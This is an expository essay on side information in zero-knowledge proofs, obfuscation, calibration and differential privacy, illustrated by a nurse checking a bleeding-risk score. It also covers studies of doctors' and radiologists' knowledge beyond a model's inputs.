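The definitions so far cover every statement and every z, including ones that nobody could find. Goldreich argues that for practical purposes it is enough if nobody can feasibly find a case in which the proof leaks. In his uniform version, an efficient program draws the statement, the prover's secret and the verifier's z together, so z can still contain information about the particular case. This version assumes only that some problems are hard for programs without advice, and Goldreich proves that repetition remains safe. The safety of repetition therefore depends on the auxiliary input, not on whether the attacker has advice.

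Goldreich believes that uniform attackers are the right model for real-world cryptography, though he calls the question somewhat controversial. Considering only uniform attackers would not help the designer of a risk score much, because it rules out only side information that no efficient process could have generated along with the case. There is no reason to think medication charts are like that.

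Birrell and Vadhan studied the case where the prover is efficient too. The password protocol needs a prover with unlimited computing power, but in practice a prover is usually an ordinary program with a secret, such as a valid colouring. For these provers, they show that a proof that meets the 1985 definition can be repeated any constant number of times, as long as the distinguishers are non-uniform or at least have the prover's secret. Such a distinguisher could run the prover's side of the protocol itself, so if a fake first run led to a noticeable difference in the second run, it could have continued the exchange on its own and exposed the fake. They left open whether the result still holds when the number of repetitions grows with the length of the input.

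The result changes if the distinguishers are uniform and know only the statement. For this case, Birrell and Vadhan construct a proof with an efficient prover that is zero-knowledge once but not twice. They assume that NP is not contained in BPP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently, even by a program that makes random choices. The prover's secret includes the information needed to recognize a password, and the distinguishers lack this information. The fake first run passes every test that the definition allows, but the prover could use her secret to recognize it as fake.

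An audit that uses only patient files has the same weakness when a nurse knows more than the auditor. In cryptography, auxiliary input removes this weakness. Birrell and Vadhan note that once the verifier has an arbitrary auxiliary input z, it no longer matters whether the distinguishers are uniform, since any advice they might use can be put into z.

### Definitions that auxiliary input defeats

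Giving z to both sides does not fix every definition. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand its code. Ideally, anything someone could efficiently learn from the rewritten code, they could also learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. The simulator in this definition can therefore run the original program but cannot read its code.

In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai asked what happens if the attacker and the simulator both receive an auxiliary input z. In their example, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. A month later she gives him a similar program for messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same secret key, so the first is auxiliary input that depends on the second.

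The main argument for dependent auxiliary input starts with a program whose outputs look random to anyone who cannot read it, and a long list of its inputs and outputs. The auxiliary input z is another program, which releases a secret bit when given a short program that reproduces the whole list. The obfuscated code is such a program, so the attacker feeds it to z and gets the bit. The simulator has the same z and can look up every entry on the list, but it cannot compress the random-looking entries into a short program, so it cannot use z to get the bit.

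The trap works only if z itself hides the bit, so z must be obfuscated too. The result is therefore that either a family of programs like z cannot be obfuscated, or no pseudorandom function can be obfuscated and neither can many encryption and signature algorithms. The proof does not assume that any particular problem is hard.

Goldwasser and Kalai also consider the case where the attacker receives z before the program to be obfuscated is chosen, so z is independent of the program. They prove, again without a hardness assumption, that many programs that answer only users who supply the solution to a puzzle cannot be obfuscated in this setting. The earlier argument that independent information can go into the test works for a distinguisher, but building in advice changes the problem when a simulator has to match the attacker. A footnote in their paper explains why. If z is part of the attacker's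 code, the simulator can be chosen afterwards with the answer to some hard calculation about z built in, but if z arrives as an input, the simulator has to do the calculation itself.

The simplest programs are point functions, which accept only one input value, as a password checker does. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that any obfuscator that works for point functions also works when the attacker has independent auxiliary input.

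The length of z can also matter. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. It is extractable if anyone who produces a valid output must, in effect, know an input that leads to it. More exactly, every efficient program that produces valid outputs must have an extractor, another efficient program that finds a matching input from the same information. Cryptographers use such functions to build proofs with very few messages. *On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2016) studied the case in which the program and its extractor both receive z, and the extractor is chosen before z.

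They prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, then extractable one-way functions do not exist when z may have any polynomial length. This weaker kind of obfuscation only has to make two programs of the same size look alike when they compute the same function. At the time, the proposed ways to achieve it rested on strong assumptions.

In their proof, Bitansky and colleagues let z be an obfuscated program that takes the function's public key, picks an input internally and returns only the matching output. An attacker who runs z gets a valid output without seeing the input. The extractor also has z, but it would have to recover the input from the obfuscated code. To show that it cannot, they replace z with a program that behaves identically but stores the output for the key in question instead of picking an input. The obfuscation keeps the extractor from telling the two programs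 apart, so an extractor that could find an input from the original could also find one from the replacement, and would thereby invert a one-way function.

If the side information z has a fixed maximum length, Bitansky and colleagues can construct extractable one-way functions, even when the attacker can run for any polynomial amount of time. They assume that one-way functions exist and that anyone can verify a long computation with little computation of their own. For slightly more general functions, more standard assumptions suffice, such as the hardness of solving linear equations that contain small errors. The same requirement can therefore be achievable when the side information is short but impossible when its length is unlimited.

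The nurse's side information is a single bit. There are ways to simulate short auxiliary input, but the traps are a reason not to assume that everything a checker might hold can be simulated. The traps rely on contrived strings, such as an obfuscated program, that nobody on a hospital ward would have. They refute a definition that covers every z, and the designer of a risk score may need a much weaker guarantee.

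### Advice and auxiliary input on the ward

General knowledge works like advice because it doesn't depend on the case being checked. A doctor's training doesn't depend on which patient comes next, and neither does her memory of how many earlier patients bled, if patients are independent. A guarantee covers this knowledge if its class of tests includes some large enough to encode it.

What counts as advice depends partly on what x contains. If the files included patients' names, a list of everyone on blood thinners would be a fixed string, and a test could look up each name in it. To pass that test with a small enough tolerance, the program would have to learn the same list. But the list grows with the number of patients, so for a large population it would exceed any reasonable bound on advice.

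This is less of an obstacle in zero-knowledge, where the guarantee has to hold for every true statement. For each input length, an attacker can choose the worst statement and use all the advice on it. But outcome indistinguishability is an average over patients, so advice about one patient in 300 can change a test's advantage by at most 1/300.

Facts about the case, such as the medication chart, correspond to auxiliary input that depends on the instance. A later outcome is an extreme example, because it is what the program's simulated outcomes are supposed to imitate. A verifier can use his auxiliary input z to decide what to ask, while a fact that arrives after the conversation can only help somebody judge the transcript. Delayed ground truth is therefore closer to extra information for the distinguisher than for the verifier.

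Checkers can get either advice or auxiliary input from other people. A neighbour in the building trade who knows what roof repairs usually cost is a source of advice. If he has been up on this roof, he also has auxiliary input. Two people may hold facts that are useless separately but decisive together, like the shares in a secret-sharing scheme. A checker's earlier conversations with a model resemble the history in a repeated proof. They are auxiliary input if they concerned the same case, and otherwise they work more like advice.

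The comparison fails because the zero-knowledge simulator gets the same auxiliary input z as the verifier, but the bleeding program does not get the nurse's chart. Cryptographers can give the simulator z because it only has to exist for the security proof to hold, so nobody has to collect a real verifier's secrets. The bleeding program has to produce a number for a real patient, using whatever the hospital has given it.

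The guarantees also have different purposes. A zero-knowledge proof should add nothing to what the verifier knows, so it makes sense to account for z by giving it to both sides. The nurse wants to know whether the prediction is right for a patient whose medication she has seen, and accounting for her knowledge in this way would remove the reason for her objection. A direct counterpart of Goldreich and Oren's definition would compare real outcomes with outcomes drawn from a prediction p(x,z). A program with the chart could satisfy that definition perfectly by predicting each group's true risk, but no program with only x could do so.

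## Guarantees that survive side information

The bleeding program's prediction of 0.3 still holds for the 300 patients as a group after the nurse has read the medication charts. About 90 of them will bleed, and a manager who orders blood for the ward can rely on that total. Calibration compares predictions with outcomes and does not involve z, so nothing the nurse learns can change whether the program is calibrated.

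### What an average implies about a hidden group

The nurse's objection concerns the patients on blood thinners, and calibration puts only a loose limit on the program's error for them. Suppose a group makes up a share γ of the patients who received the prediction v, and a fraction r of the group has the event. The events in the group cannot outnumber all the events, so γr is at most v. The non-events in the group cannot outnumber all the non-events, so γ(1 − r) is at most 1 − v. Together these give

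1 − (1 − v)/γ ≤ r ≤ v/γ

If the prediction is 0.3 and the group contains nine tenths of the patients, the group's bleeding rate must be between 22% and 33%. If the group contains one third of them, as on the ward, its rate can be anywhere from 0 to 90%. Calibration therefore limits how far a large group's rate can be from the prediction, even if nobody has thought to record that group, but does little to limit this for small groups.

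Better overall accuracy does not necessarily reduce a model's average errors within groups. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, simulated people with five continuous characteristics and two yes-or-no ones, which stood for gender and ethnicity. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, often had a lower squared error than a linear model but could still have larger average errors within the groups. The linear model's group errors grew when Ye and Li removed gender and ethnicity from its input. Fitting a linear model by least squares makes its average error on the training data zero in any group marked by one of its input variables, but removing that variable removes the guarantee.

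### Side information that the file already covers

Side information can be related to the outcome without threatening the guarantee. Suppose a hospital's files record age, and a nurse notices which patients have grey hair. Grey-haired patients bleed more often because they tend to be older, but among patients of the same age, hair colour makes no difference. In the notation used so far, q(x,z) equals p*(x).

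A test on x alone can then do the work of any test that uses z. If 80% of seventy-year-olds have grey hair, a test that accepts grey-haired patients who bled will accept a seventy-year-old who bled with probability 0.8, whether the outcome is real or simulated. In general, one can replace a test A with its average over z among patients with the same file:

Ā(x, o) = E[A(x, z, o) | x]

Ā accepts both real and simulated samples at the same rates as A, so the two tests have the same advantage. If the class of tests contains Ā, the original guarantee covers the nurse.

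However, the class may not contain Ā. At the second hospital described earlier, the files contain the medication in encrypted form, so computing Ā would require breaking the encryption. No class of feasible tests contains that computation, so the nurse keeps her advantage. For grey hair, by contrast, computing Ā requires only a table of proportions by age.

If z adds a little information, the guarantee weakens by a matching amount. Splitting the gap q − p into q − p* and p* − p, as before, gives

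advantage of A ≤ advantage of Ā + √( I(O;Z|X) / 2 )

For example, if the guarantee limits Ā to 0.01 and z adds 0.0002 nats, no test that uses z can have an advantage above 0.02.

Ye and Li reach a similar condition for a multicalibrated predictor to stay multicalibrated in a new population. They assume that the mix of files changes but the risk for any given file does not. Moving to the new population is then equivalent to weighting each patient by how common such files are there relative to the original population. The guarantee holds there to the extent that the class can represent these weights. A nurse who looks only at grey-haired patients makes such a shift, with weights proportional to the share of patients with grey hair at each age.

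Ye and Li also identify the class that such a predictor covers when a developer builds it by boosting, the find-and-correct method described earlier. That class can be much richer than the set of tests the developer started with, so the predictor may be safe against more averages of the form Ā than anyone explicitly checked.

### Proxies for a group nobody recorded

When z does affect the outcome, a developer may still be able to guess it from the file. In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who has files with outcomes but no record of z. Somebody else has files with z but no outcomes, and uses them to train a proxy, a rule that guesses from x who belongs to a group. This second party also reports the proxy's error rate, err, the share of people whose group membership it guesses wrong.

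Measure the program's error on a group, as in the earlier discussion of weights, by the average error within the group multiplied by the group's share of the population. Bharti and colleagues prove that

error on the true group ≤ error on the proxy group + min( err, √(MSE × err) )

where MSE is the program's mean squared error. The two group errors can differ only because of people whom the proxy misclassifies. Each of them contributes at most 1, since predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the total difference is at most err. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the other limit, √(MSE × err), which is the smaller of the two when the program predicts outcomes better than the proxy predicts membership. The same bound holds for the calibration error. The developer can estimate every term on the right without ever seeing z and o for the same person.

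On the ward, all the files are identical, so a fixed rule can only put everybody in the group or nobody. The proxy "nobody takes blood thinners" is wrong for a third of the patients. It leaves the group empty, so the error on that group is zero. The program's mean squared error is 0.21, which gives a bound of √(0.21 × ⅓) = 0.265. The true error is ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.133, which is below the bound.

The bound is twice the true error, but no method could have come very close to the true error with the same data. The two sets of records show that a third of the patients take blood thinners and that 30% of all patients bleed. As calculated above, the bleeding rate among patients on blood thinners could then be 90%, which would make the error ⅓ × 0.6 = 0.2. Any valid bound must therefore be at least 0.2.

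A good proxy makes the bound much more useful. Suppose the files also recorded a heart condition that identified who takes blood thinners in all but 5% of cases. If the developer corrected the predictions until the error on the proxy group was zero, the error on the true group would be at most 0.05. The average error for patients on blood thinners could still be as high as 0.15, because they are only a third of the population.

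Bharti and colleagues tried the method on survey data from about 200,000 Californians. In one experiment, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 without data on their race. The proxy for white women misclassified 12.2% of people, and the one for Black women 2.7%. When the researchers corrected the model on the proxy groups, the bound on its calibration error in the true groups fell from 0.21 to 0.13. In another experiment, a model without data on people's sex predicted who had public health insurance. The proxy for women had an error rate of 7.9%, helped by data on who had given birth in the past year, and the correction lowered the bound from 0.25 to 0.09.

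They also used 127,118 chest X-rays and inferred sex and race from the images. For the weakest of three models, the correction reduced the bound from 0.42 to 0.13. The other two started at 0.11 and 0.12 and barely improved. Their calibration error on the proxy groups was already about 0.03, so most of the bound came from the proxies' mistakes, which a developer who lacks z cannot reduce.

The overall bound can be uninformative for small groups, because the error is weighted by the group's share of the population and so can never exceed that share. Any group that contains less than 13% of the people, for example, automatically meets a bound of 0.13. Someone concerned about a small group needs the separate bound for that group, which uses the error rate of that group's own proxy.

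### Simulating short side information

A program can also generate realistic-looking values of z without trying to guess each patient's value correctly. Jetchev and Pietrzak (2013), in *How to Fake Auxiliary Input*, proved that this takes a reasonable amount of computation if z is short. Let z be a string of ℓ bits, related to x in any way. For every class of tests and every tolerance ε, there is a simulator h that reads x and outputs ℓ bits, such that no test in the class can distinguish (x, z) from (x, h(x)) with an advantage of ε or more. The simulator is more complex than the tests by a factor that depends only on ℓ and ε.

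How hard z is to compute from x does not matter. At the second hospital, a simulator could pick a third of the patients at random and list them as taking blood thinners. Anyone who could decrypt the files would see that most of these entries were unfounded, but no feasible test would detect this.

The simulator starts by giving every possible value of z the same probability. If a test can distinguish its output from real samples, the builder shifts probability towards the values that the test associates with real samples, then looks for another successful test. These shifts can make some probabilities negative, and Jetchev and Pietrzak describe keeping the probabilities valid as the most delicate part of their proof.

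They claimed that the simulator would be larger than the tests by a factor of order 2^(3ℓ)/ε². Skorski (2015), in *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited*, found two errors in this bound. One was a missing factor of 2^ℓ. The other was more serious, because the simulator's relative size grew with 1/ε⁴, not 1/ε². Skorski then repaired the construction. After each shift, his algorithm finds the most negative probability, sets it to zero and spreads the deficit over the other values, which keeps the total negative amount small. This restored the 1/ε², but with a factor of 2^(5ℓ). The published version of his paper adds a factor of log(1/ε).

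The error affected Jetchev and Pietrzak's security proof for a stream cipher designed to stay secure even if an attacker learns a few bits of its secret state in every round. Skorski worked out an example with 16 rounds, three leaked bits per round and the AES cipher with a 256-bit key as a component, aiming to keep the attacker's advantage below 2⁻⁴⁰. With the corrected version of the original bound, the proof gave no guarantee, however small the attacker. With Skorski's bound, it covered attackers of size up to about 2⁶⁶.

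Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, later reduced the factor to 2^ℓ/ε², up to logarithmic terms. With a tolerance of 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, the four bounds give these factors:

| Bound | Factor | 1 bit | 10 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetchev and Pietrzak, as first claimed | 2^(3ℓ)/ε² | 800 | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁹² |
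| The same result after correction | 2^(4ℓ)/ε⁴ | 160,000 | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹²⁴ |
| Skorski | 2^(5ℓ)/ε² | 3,200 | 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁵² |
| Chen and colleagues | 2^ℓ/ε² | 200 | 100,000 | 10³² |

At this tolerance, Skorski's bound is worse than the corrected original for ten bits. It helps at the far smaller tolerances that cryptographers need. If the logarithmic terms in the last row include a factor of ℓ, the figures in that row become about a million for ten bits and 10³⁴ for 100 bits.

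With a large computer, this method can therefore simulate ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, at least when the tests are simple. It cannot simulate a hundred bits, which is about the size of a dozen characters of ordinary text, so a single line in a nurse's notes can be too long for it.

A much more efficient simulator is unlikely. Chen and colleagues proved that the overhead factor must be at least of order 2^ℓ/ε² for any simulator that treats the tests as black boxes and satisfies one further mild restriction. Jetchev and Pietrzak give another reason for the 2^ℓ. Cryptographers believe that some functions, including one based on AES, become 2^ℓ times easier to invert for an attacker who learns ℓ bits about the secret. If those bits could be simulated with little computation, an attacker could use simulated bits instead of the leak.

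Side information z can be harmful even if it can be simulated. Jetchev and Pietrzak use their lemma to reprove a result by Chung, Lui and Pass, that every interactive proof in which the prover's messages are short satisfies a weak form of zero-knowledge. This holds even if the prover hands over a short secret. The simulator can be larger than the tests and has to pass only those tests, so it can output a string that looks like the secret, while the real verifier gets the secret itself.

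### Simulating the outcome as well

A yes-or-no outcome o is one bit of information related to x. If o replaces z in the lemma, h(x) is a simulated outcome, and the probability that it equals 1 is a prediction p(x). The lemma then gives outcome indistinguishability for a board that sees only files and outcomes. Jetchev and Pietrzak show that the one-bit case also yields an earlier theorem by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan. They derive it using only tests that accept when the outcome is 1 and the case belongs to some group, such as the earlier test for patients over eighty who survived.

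One can also apply the lemma to z and o together, as a string of ℓ + 1 bits. On the ward, the simulator would produce four kinds of record in their true proportions:

| | Bleed | No bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners | 23.3% | 10% |
| No blood thinners | 6.7% | 60% |

A board that received these records with the files would have an advantage of zero, even though the records include the medication. The nurse would still notice that the simulated medication contradicted her chart for four patients in nine. If she replaced it with the real medication and kept the simulated outcome, 30% of the patients in each group would bleed, and she would again have an advantage of 0.267.

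The program could also give two forecasts for every patient, 0.7 if the patient takes blood thinners and 0.1 if not. The nurse could choose the one that matches the patient's real medication, so the program would not need that information. Outcomes drawn from that forecast would be indistinguishable from real ones, even to her. But if the hospital wants a single number from the file alone, the program has to give a weighted average of the two forecasts, which is 0.3 again.

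To learn either the joint simulator or the pair of forecasts, a developer needs records that contain x, z and o for the same patients. Separate records like those Bharti and colleagues assume would not be enough. On the ward, a simulator in which nobody on blood thinners ever bleeds would fit those records as well as the correct one. The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the length of z. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, so a developer who wanted a hundred patients for each would need more than 100,000 in total, even if all the combinations were equally common.

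### Tests with more computing power

In the constructions so far, the simulator is larger than the tests it has to pass. Dwork and Tankala (2025) prove in *Supersimulators* that it can be much smaller. For any rule that determines outcomes from files, however complicated, there is a size s and a simulator no larger than s that passes every test of size up to s¹⁰⁰, with a tolerance of 0.1. Dwork and Tankala point out that the code-access construction of Dwork, Kim and colleagues already implied this, although nobody had explored its consequences.

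Dwork and Tankala fix the outcomes first and then choose the simulator's size. This order avoids the problem raised by earlier results, which seemed to rule out such simulators. For any given size, researchers had constructed outcomes, dependent on that size, that no simulator of that size could imitate well enough to pass somewhat larger tests.

A suitable size must exist for the same reason that repeated correction of a predictor must end. Each time a much larger test exposes the simulator, the builder can add that test to it, which makes the simulator larger. The builder can do this only a limited number of times, so at some size no test within the permitted range exposes the simulator.

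That size may be enormous. In this example, Dwork and Tankala's upper limit on s is n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰. This is polynomial because the power does not depend on n, but no computer could hold a program that large even if the files had only two bits. The theorem proves that supersimulators exist, but it does not help in building a risk score.

The tests in the theorem receive only the file and the outcome, so a supersimulator's guarantee also doesn't cover facts missing from the file, and a supersimulator would not stop the nurse at the first hospital.

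The second hospital is different, at least in principle. If a test of size s¹⁰⁰ could decrypt the files, it could also reproduce the nurse's test. The supersimulator would have to pass that test, so the nurse's advantage would be at most 0.1. The theorem therefore covers checkers who work out more from the file than the program does, such as a specialist who spends an hour on a scan, but not checkers who have seen information that isn't in the file.

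In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, Dwork and Tankala (2026) use supersimulators to study which properties of an unknown yes-or-no function a small program can test with a fixed number of labelled examples. These properties depend only on the function's averages over groups that a small program can identify from x, up to small changes in the function. An auditor who has only a few files and their outcomes is therefore in effect checking group averages, and only for groups that can be identified from the files.

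### Promises that compare two situations

Privacy researchers have found a kind of guarantee that holds whatever the other party knows. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, showed that no useful database can meet this standard. Suppose that a person's height is private, that a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and that somebody knows the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals relatively little by itself, but anyone who knows it can use the database to work out Gross's height, even if she is not in the database.

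*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives a fuller version of the general proof, which turns any useful answer into a key. In a simple version, the database publishes a total that nobody could have predicted, and an adversary has heard that a certain patient has a disease exactly when the total is even. The tip is useless alone, since the total is as likely to be odd as even, but together with the published total it reveals the diagnosis. The full proof does the same for longer secrets. It also covers databases that add noise to their answers, with a technique that recovers the same key from slightly different versions of an answer.

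Dwork and Naor acknowledge that the adversary in the proof is arguably contrived, but conclude that the obstacle is the database's usefulness. Encryption avoids this problem because only the intended recipient, not the eavesdropper, has the key. No key can protect a database in this way, because the person it is meant to inform may also be the adversary.

Dwork's alternative, differential privacy, compares two situations. Let D₁ and D₂ be databases that are identical except that one of them includes one more person. A randomized procedure K for answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible answers,

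Pr[K(D₁) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) is in S]

If ε is 0.1, including a person's data makes any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone who started out 50% sure that the person was in the database could end up at most about 52.5% sure.

The people who run a database can achieve this by adding random noise to the numbers they publish. Adding one person changes the number of diabetics in a database by at most one, so the inequality holds if the noise comes from a two-sided exponential distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, the published number is typically off by about ten people, which matters little in a database of a million. The protection is weaker for groups, since the factor for c people is e^(εc).

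The guarantee holds against any side information because its probabilities come only from the noise. The inequality stays the same even if an adversary knows everything about everyone else in the database, or has the tip about Terry Gross, as long as the adversary does not know the noise. The adversary may still learn Gross's height, but the guarantee ensures that her participation in the database makes this hardly any more likely.

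A relative promise about predictions would likewise hold the checker's knowledge fixed and compare two programs. The natural comparison is with the best program that has the same input, which predicts p*(x). For a test A that may use any z, write Δₚ(A) for the difference between its acceptance rates on real outcomes and on outcomes drawn from p. The formula for the nurse's advantage gives

| Δₚ(A) − Δₚ*(A) | ≤ E|p*(x) − p(x)|

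The right-hand side does not depend on z. If it is small, a checker will find hardly more fault with this program than with the best one that reads the same file, whatever she knows. It is zero for the bleeding program, and the nurse's advantage would be 0.267 against either that program or the best one.

Nobody can observe p*, so a promise about accuracy would be more realistic. A developer could promise that no rule in a large class of rules that read only the file has a mean squared error lower than the program's by more than some small amount. This covers every rule in the class, including any that the nurse thinks of because of what she knows. For example, after thinking about the patients on blood thinners, she might propose 0.7 for everyone, but that would raise the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.37.

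Such a promise has a weaker basis than differential privacy. The people who run a database choose the noise, so they can prove their guarantee without knowing anything about the individuals in it. A developer has to use past outcomes to estimate how well the competing rules predict, and the estimates may be wrong if future patients are different. The promise also doesn't help the patients on blood thinners. The nurse learns only that no other program with the same files would have done better overall.

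## How much human checkers know beyond the model's input

The nurse's advantage of 0.267 was easy to calculate because the example stated which patients took blood thinners. In practice, what a checker knows beyond the file is often unrecorded. A researcher who wants to measure it usually has the file x, the outcome o and the checker's judgment, such as a decision to admit the patient, but not z. Alur and colleagues showed that x, o and the judgment can be enough to detect side information.

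### Swapping judgments between identical cases

Their method, ExpertTest, compares patients who have the same file. Write d for the expert's judgment. The null hypothesis is

o and d are independent, given x

The condition means that, among patients with the same file, those the expert thought were in danger fare no worse than the others. It holds if she works from the file alone, however well or badly she reads it. It also holds if she knows more but the extra facts are irrelevant to the outcome or don't influence her. If the condition is false, her judgments contain information about the outcome that no algorithm could extract from the file.

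To test the hypothesis, a researcher finds pairs of patients with identical files, keeps the outcomes fixed, and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two judgments. The researcher makes K shuffled copies of the data this way, perhaps a thousand, and counts the expert's errors in each. If the null hypothesis is true, two patients with the same file could just as easily have received each other's judgments, so the original should look like one more shuffled copy. Let τ be the share of copies with fewer errors than the original, with ties settled at random. If τ is no larger than a chosen level α, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis with a p-value of α + 1/(K + 1).

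Suppose the nurse on the ward from the running example predicts a bleed for every patient on blood thinners and for nobody else. A swap changes her number of errors only if the two patients differ in both her prediction and their outcome. Out of 100 random pairs, about 44 contain one patient on blood thinners and one who is not. In about 28 of these, only the patient on blood thinners bleeds, so a swap would turn two correct predictions into errors. In about one pair, only the other patient bleeds, so a swap would correct two errors.

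If the researcher swapped the nurse's judgments within every pair, her accuracy would fall from 83.3% to 56.7%. The drop equals her advantage, because a judgment made about another patient with the same file is related to the outcome only through that file, as is her own judgment to a simulated outcome. For yes-or-no judgments, the swaps therefore also estimate how well the expert could tell real outcomes from those simulated by the best predictor with the same input.

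Identical files are rare when x contains precise measurements. ExpertTest then pairs the most similar cases, which can cause false alarms, because an expert may judge two patients differently on the basis of small differences in their files. Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most

α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

where L is the number of pairs and ε measures how far any pair departs from a fair coin toss under the null hypothesis. For identical files ε is zero. In one of their simulations, the expert had no side information and the files held three continuous measurements. When they forced all 500 cases into pairs, the test wrongly reported side information every time.

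Using only a few close pairs avoids this but makes the test weaker. In another simulation, exactly one patient in each pair had the event. With 150 pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who picked the right patient 60% of the time. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the same chance of detection.

### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A common aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and heart failure, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score leaves out blood thinners, which can make bleeding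 worse. They may also be missing from the medical record, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had one of these adverse outcomes. The doctors' decisions compare with simple cutoffs on the score as follows:

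| Rule | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Adverse outcomes caught | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The cutoff at 7 is 24 percentage points more accurate than the doctors. Using it would have avoided about 1,250 unnecessary admissions, but it would also have sent home about 400 of the roughly 1,500 patients who went on to have an adverse outcome. The doctors sent home about 15 of those 1,500. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, unlike doctors. The cutoff that catches as many adverse outcomes as the doctors did has an accuracy of only 53%.

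The swaps compare doctors with each other's decisions on identical patients, so a general preference for admitting people doesn't affect them. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs that matched on all nine inputs. In 956 of them, a swap left the number of errors unchanged. In 42 it raised the number, and in 2 it lowered it. If chance had decided which patient in each of those 44 pairs got which decision, a split this favourable to the doctors would occur about once in 18 billion tries. (The test itself reports only a p-value below 0.001, because 1,000 shuffled copies cannot give a smaller one than 1/1001.)

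Swapping every pair would lower the doctors' accuracy by four percentage points, so for these patients their decisions had an advantage of about 0.04 over the best possible prediction from the nine inputs, compared with 0.267 for the nurse. The doctors may have had considerably more useful knowledge than this figure reflects, because a yes-or-no decision that is "yes" for 86% of patients reveals little of it.

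Some of the information could have come from the exact laboratory values, which doctors see but the score sorts into a few bands, as it does with haemoglobin. When Alur and colleagues repeated the test with the exact values, no two patients were identical, but the 1,000 closest pairs still gave 36 swaps that raised the error and 6 that lowered it. Banding therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. The test covers only algorithms that see these nine inputs, so a model trained on the whole medical record might still pick up much of what the doctors used.

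Another possible explanation is that the admission decisions changed the outcomes. If being admitted makes a patient more likely to get a procedure, admission will predict procedures even when the doctor knows nothing beyond the model's input. At these hospitals, a specialist usually decided later whether to do a procedure, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Doctors can also be less accurate because their judgments are noisy, even when they know something important that the algorithm doesn't. Alur and colleagues simulated their example of an expert who sees an unrecorded factor but uses it crudely. Her mean squared error was twice the algorithm's, 2.67 against 1.33, and even the best rescaling of her forecasts reduced it only to 1.92. ExpertTest still detected her side information in 94% of the simulated datasets. Alur and colleagues also cite a real example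 of noise from a study by Eren and Mocan, in which judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

### Showing radiologists the patient's history

ExpertTest can show that experts have side information but not what it consists of. An experimenter can find out how much a particular kind matters by giving it to some experts and withholding it from others. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI system's predictions, or with both. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes.

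The AI system, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used no other information about the patients, partly because privacy rules make large collections of medical notes hard to assemble. The patient's history was therefore side information relative to CheXpert. It can matter a great deal in a single case. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be pus, blood or other fluid. Pneumonia is a likely cause if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there has been no cough.

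Radiologists differ widely in skill, so the experiment compared each one's work across conditions. Most of them, 159, read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The other 35 read patients first without the AI's predictions and then with them. The radiologists gave a probability that a given abnormality was present in each patient. Agarwal and colleagues compared these probabilities with the verdict of five experienced chest specialists, coded as 0 or 1.

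The radiologists' average distance from the specialists' verdict was about 0.22, and access to the history reduced it by 4.0%. CheXpert's predictions did not reduce it significantly, even though CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved about 18% closer to the predictions, which improved their accuracy when the predictions were confidently negative but reduced it when they were uncertain.

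According to the statistical model that best fits their answers, the radiologists gave CheXpert's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent evidence, although the predictions were based on the same X-ray. If the same shadow influences both the prediction and the radiologist's own reading, treating the two as independent counts the shadow twice. A checker who consults a model can double-count evidence in this way even if everything she knows is true.

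The average gain of 4% is small, but the history could have helped slightly with every patient, or made no difference to most and changed the diagnosis for a few. The five specialists who set the verdict also saw the history, so some of the improvement may have come from giving radiologists the same evidence as the people they had to agree with. The result holds for several other ways of constructing the verdict, but all of them rely on radiologists' opinions rather than on what later happened to the patient.

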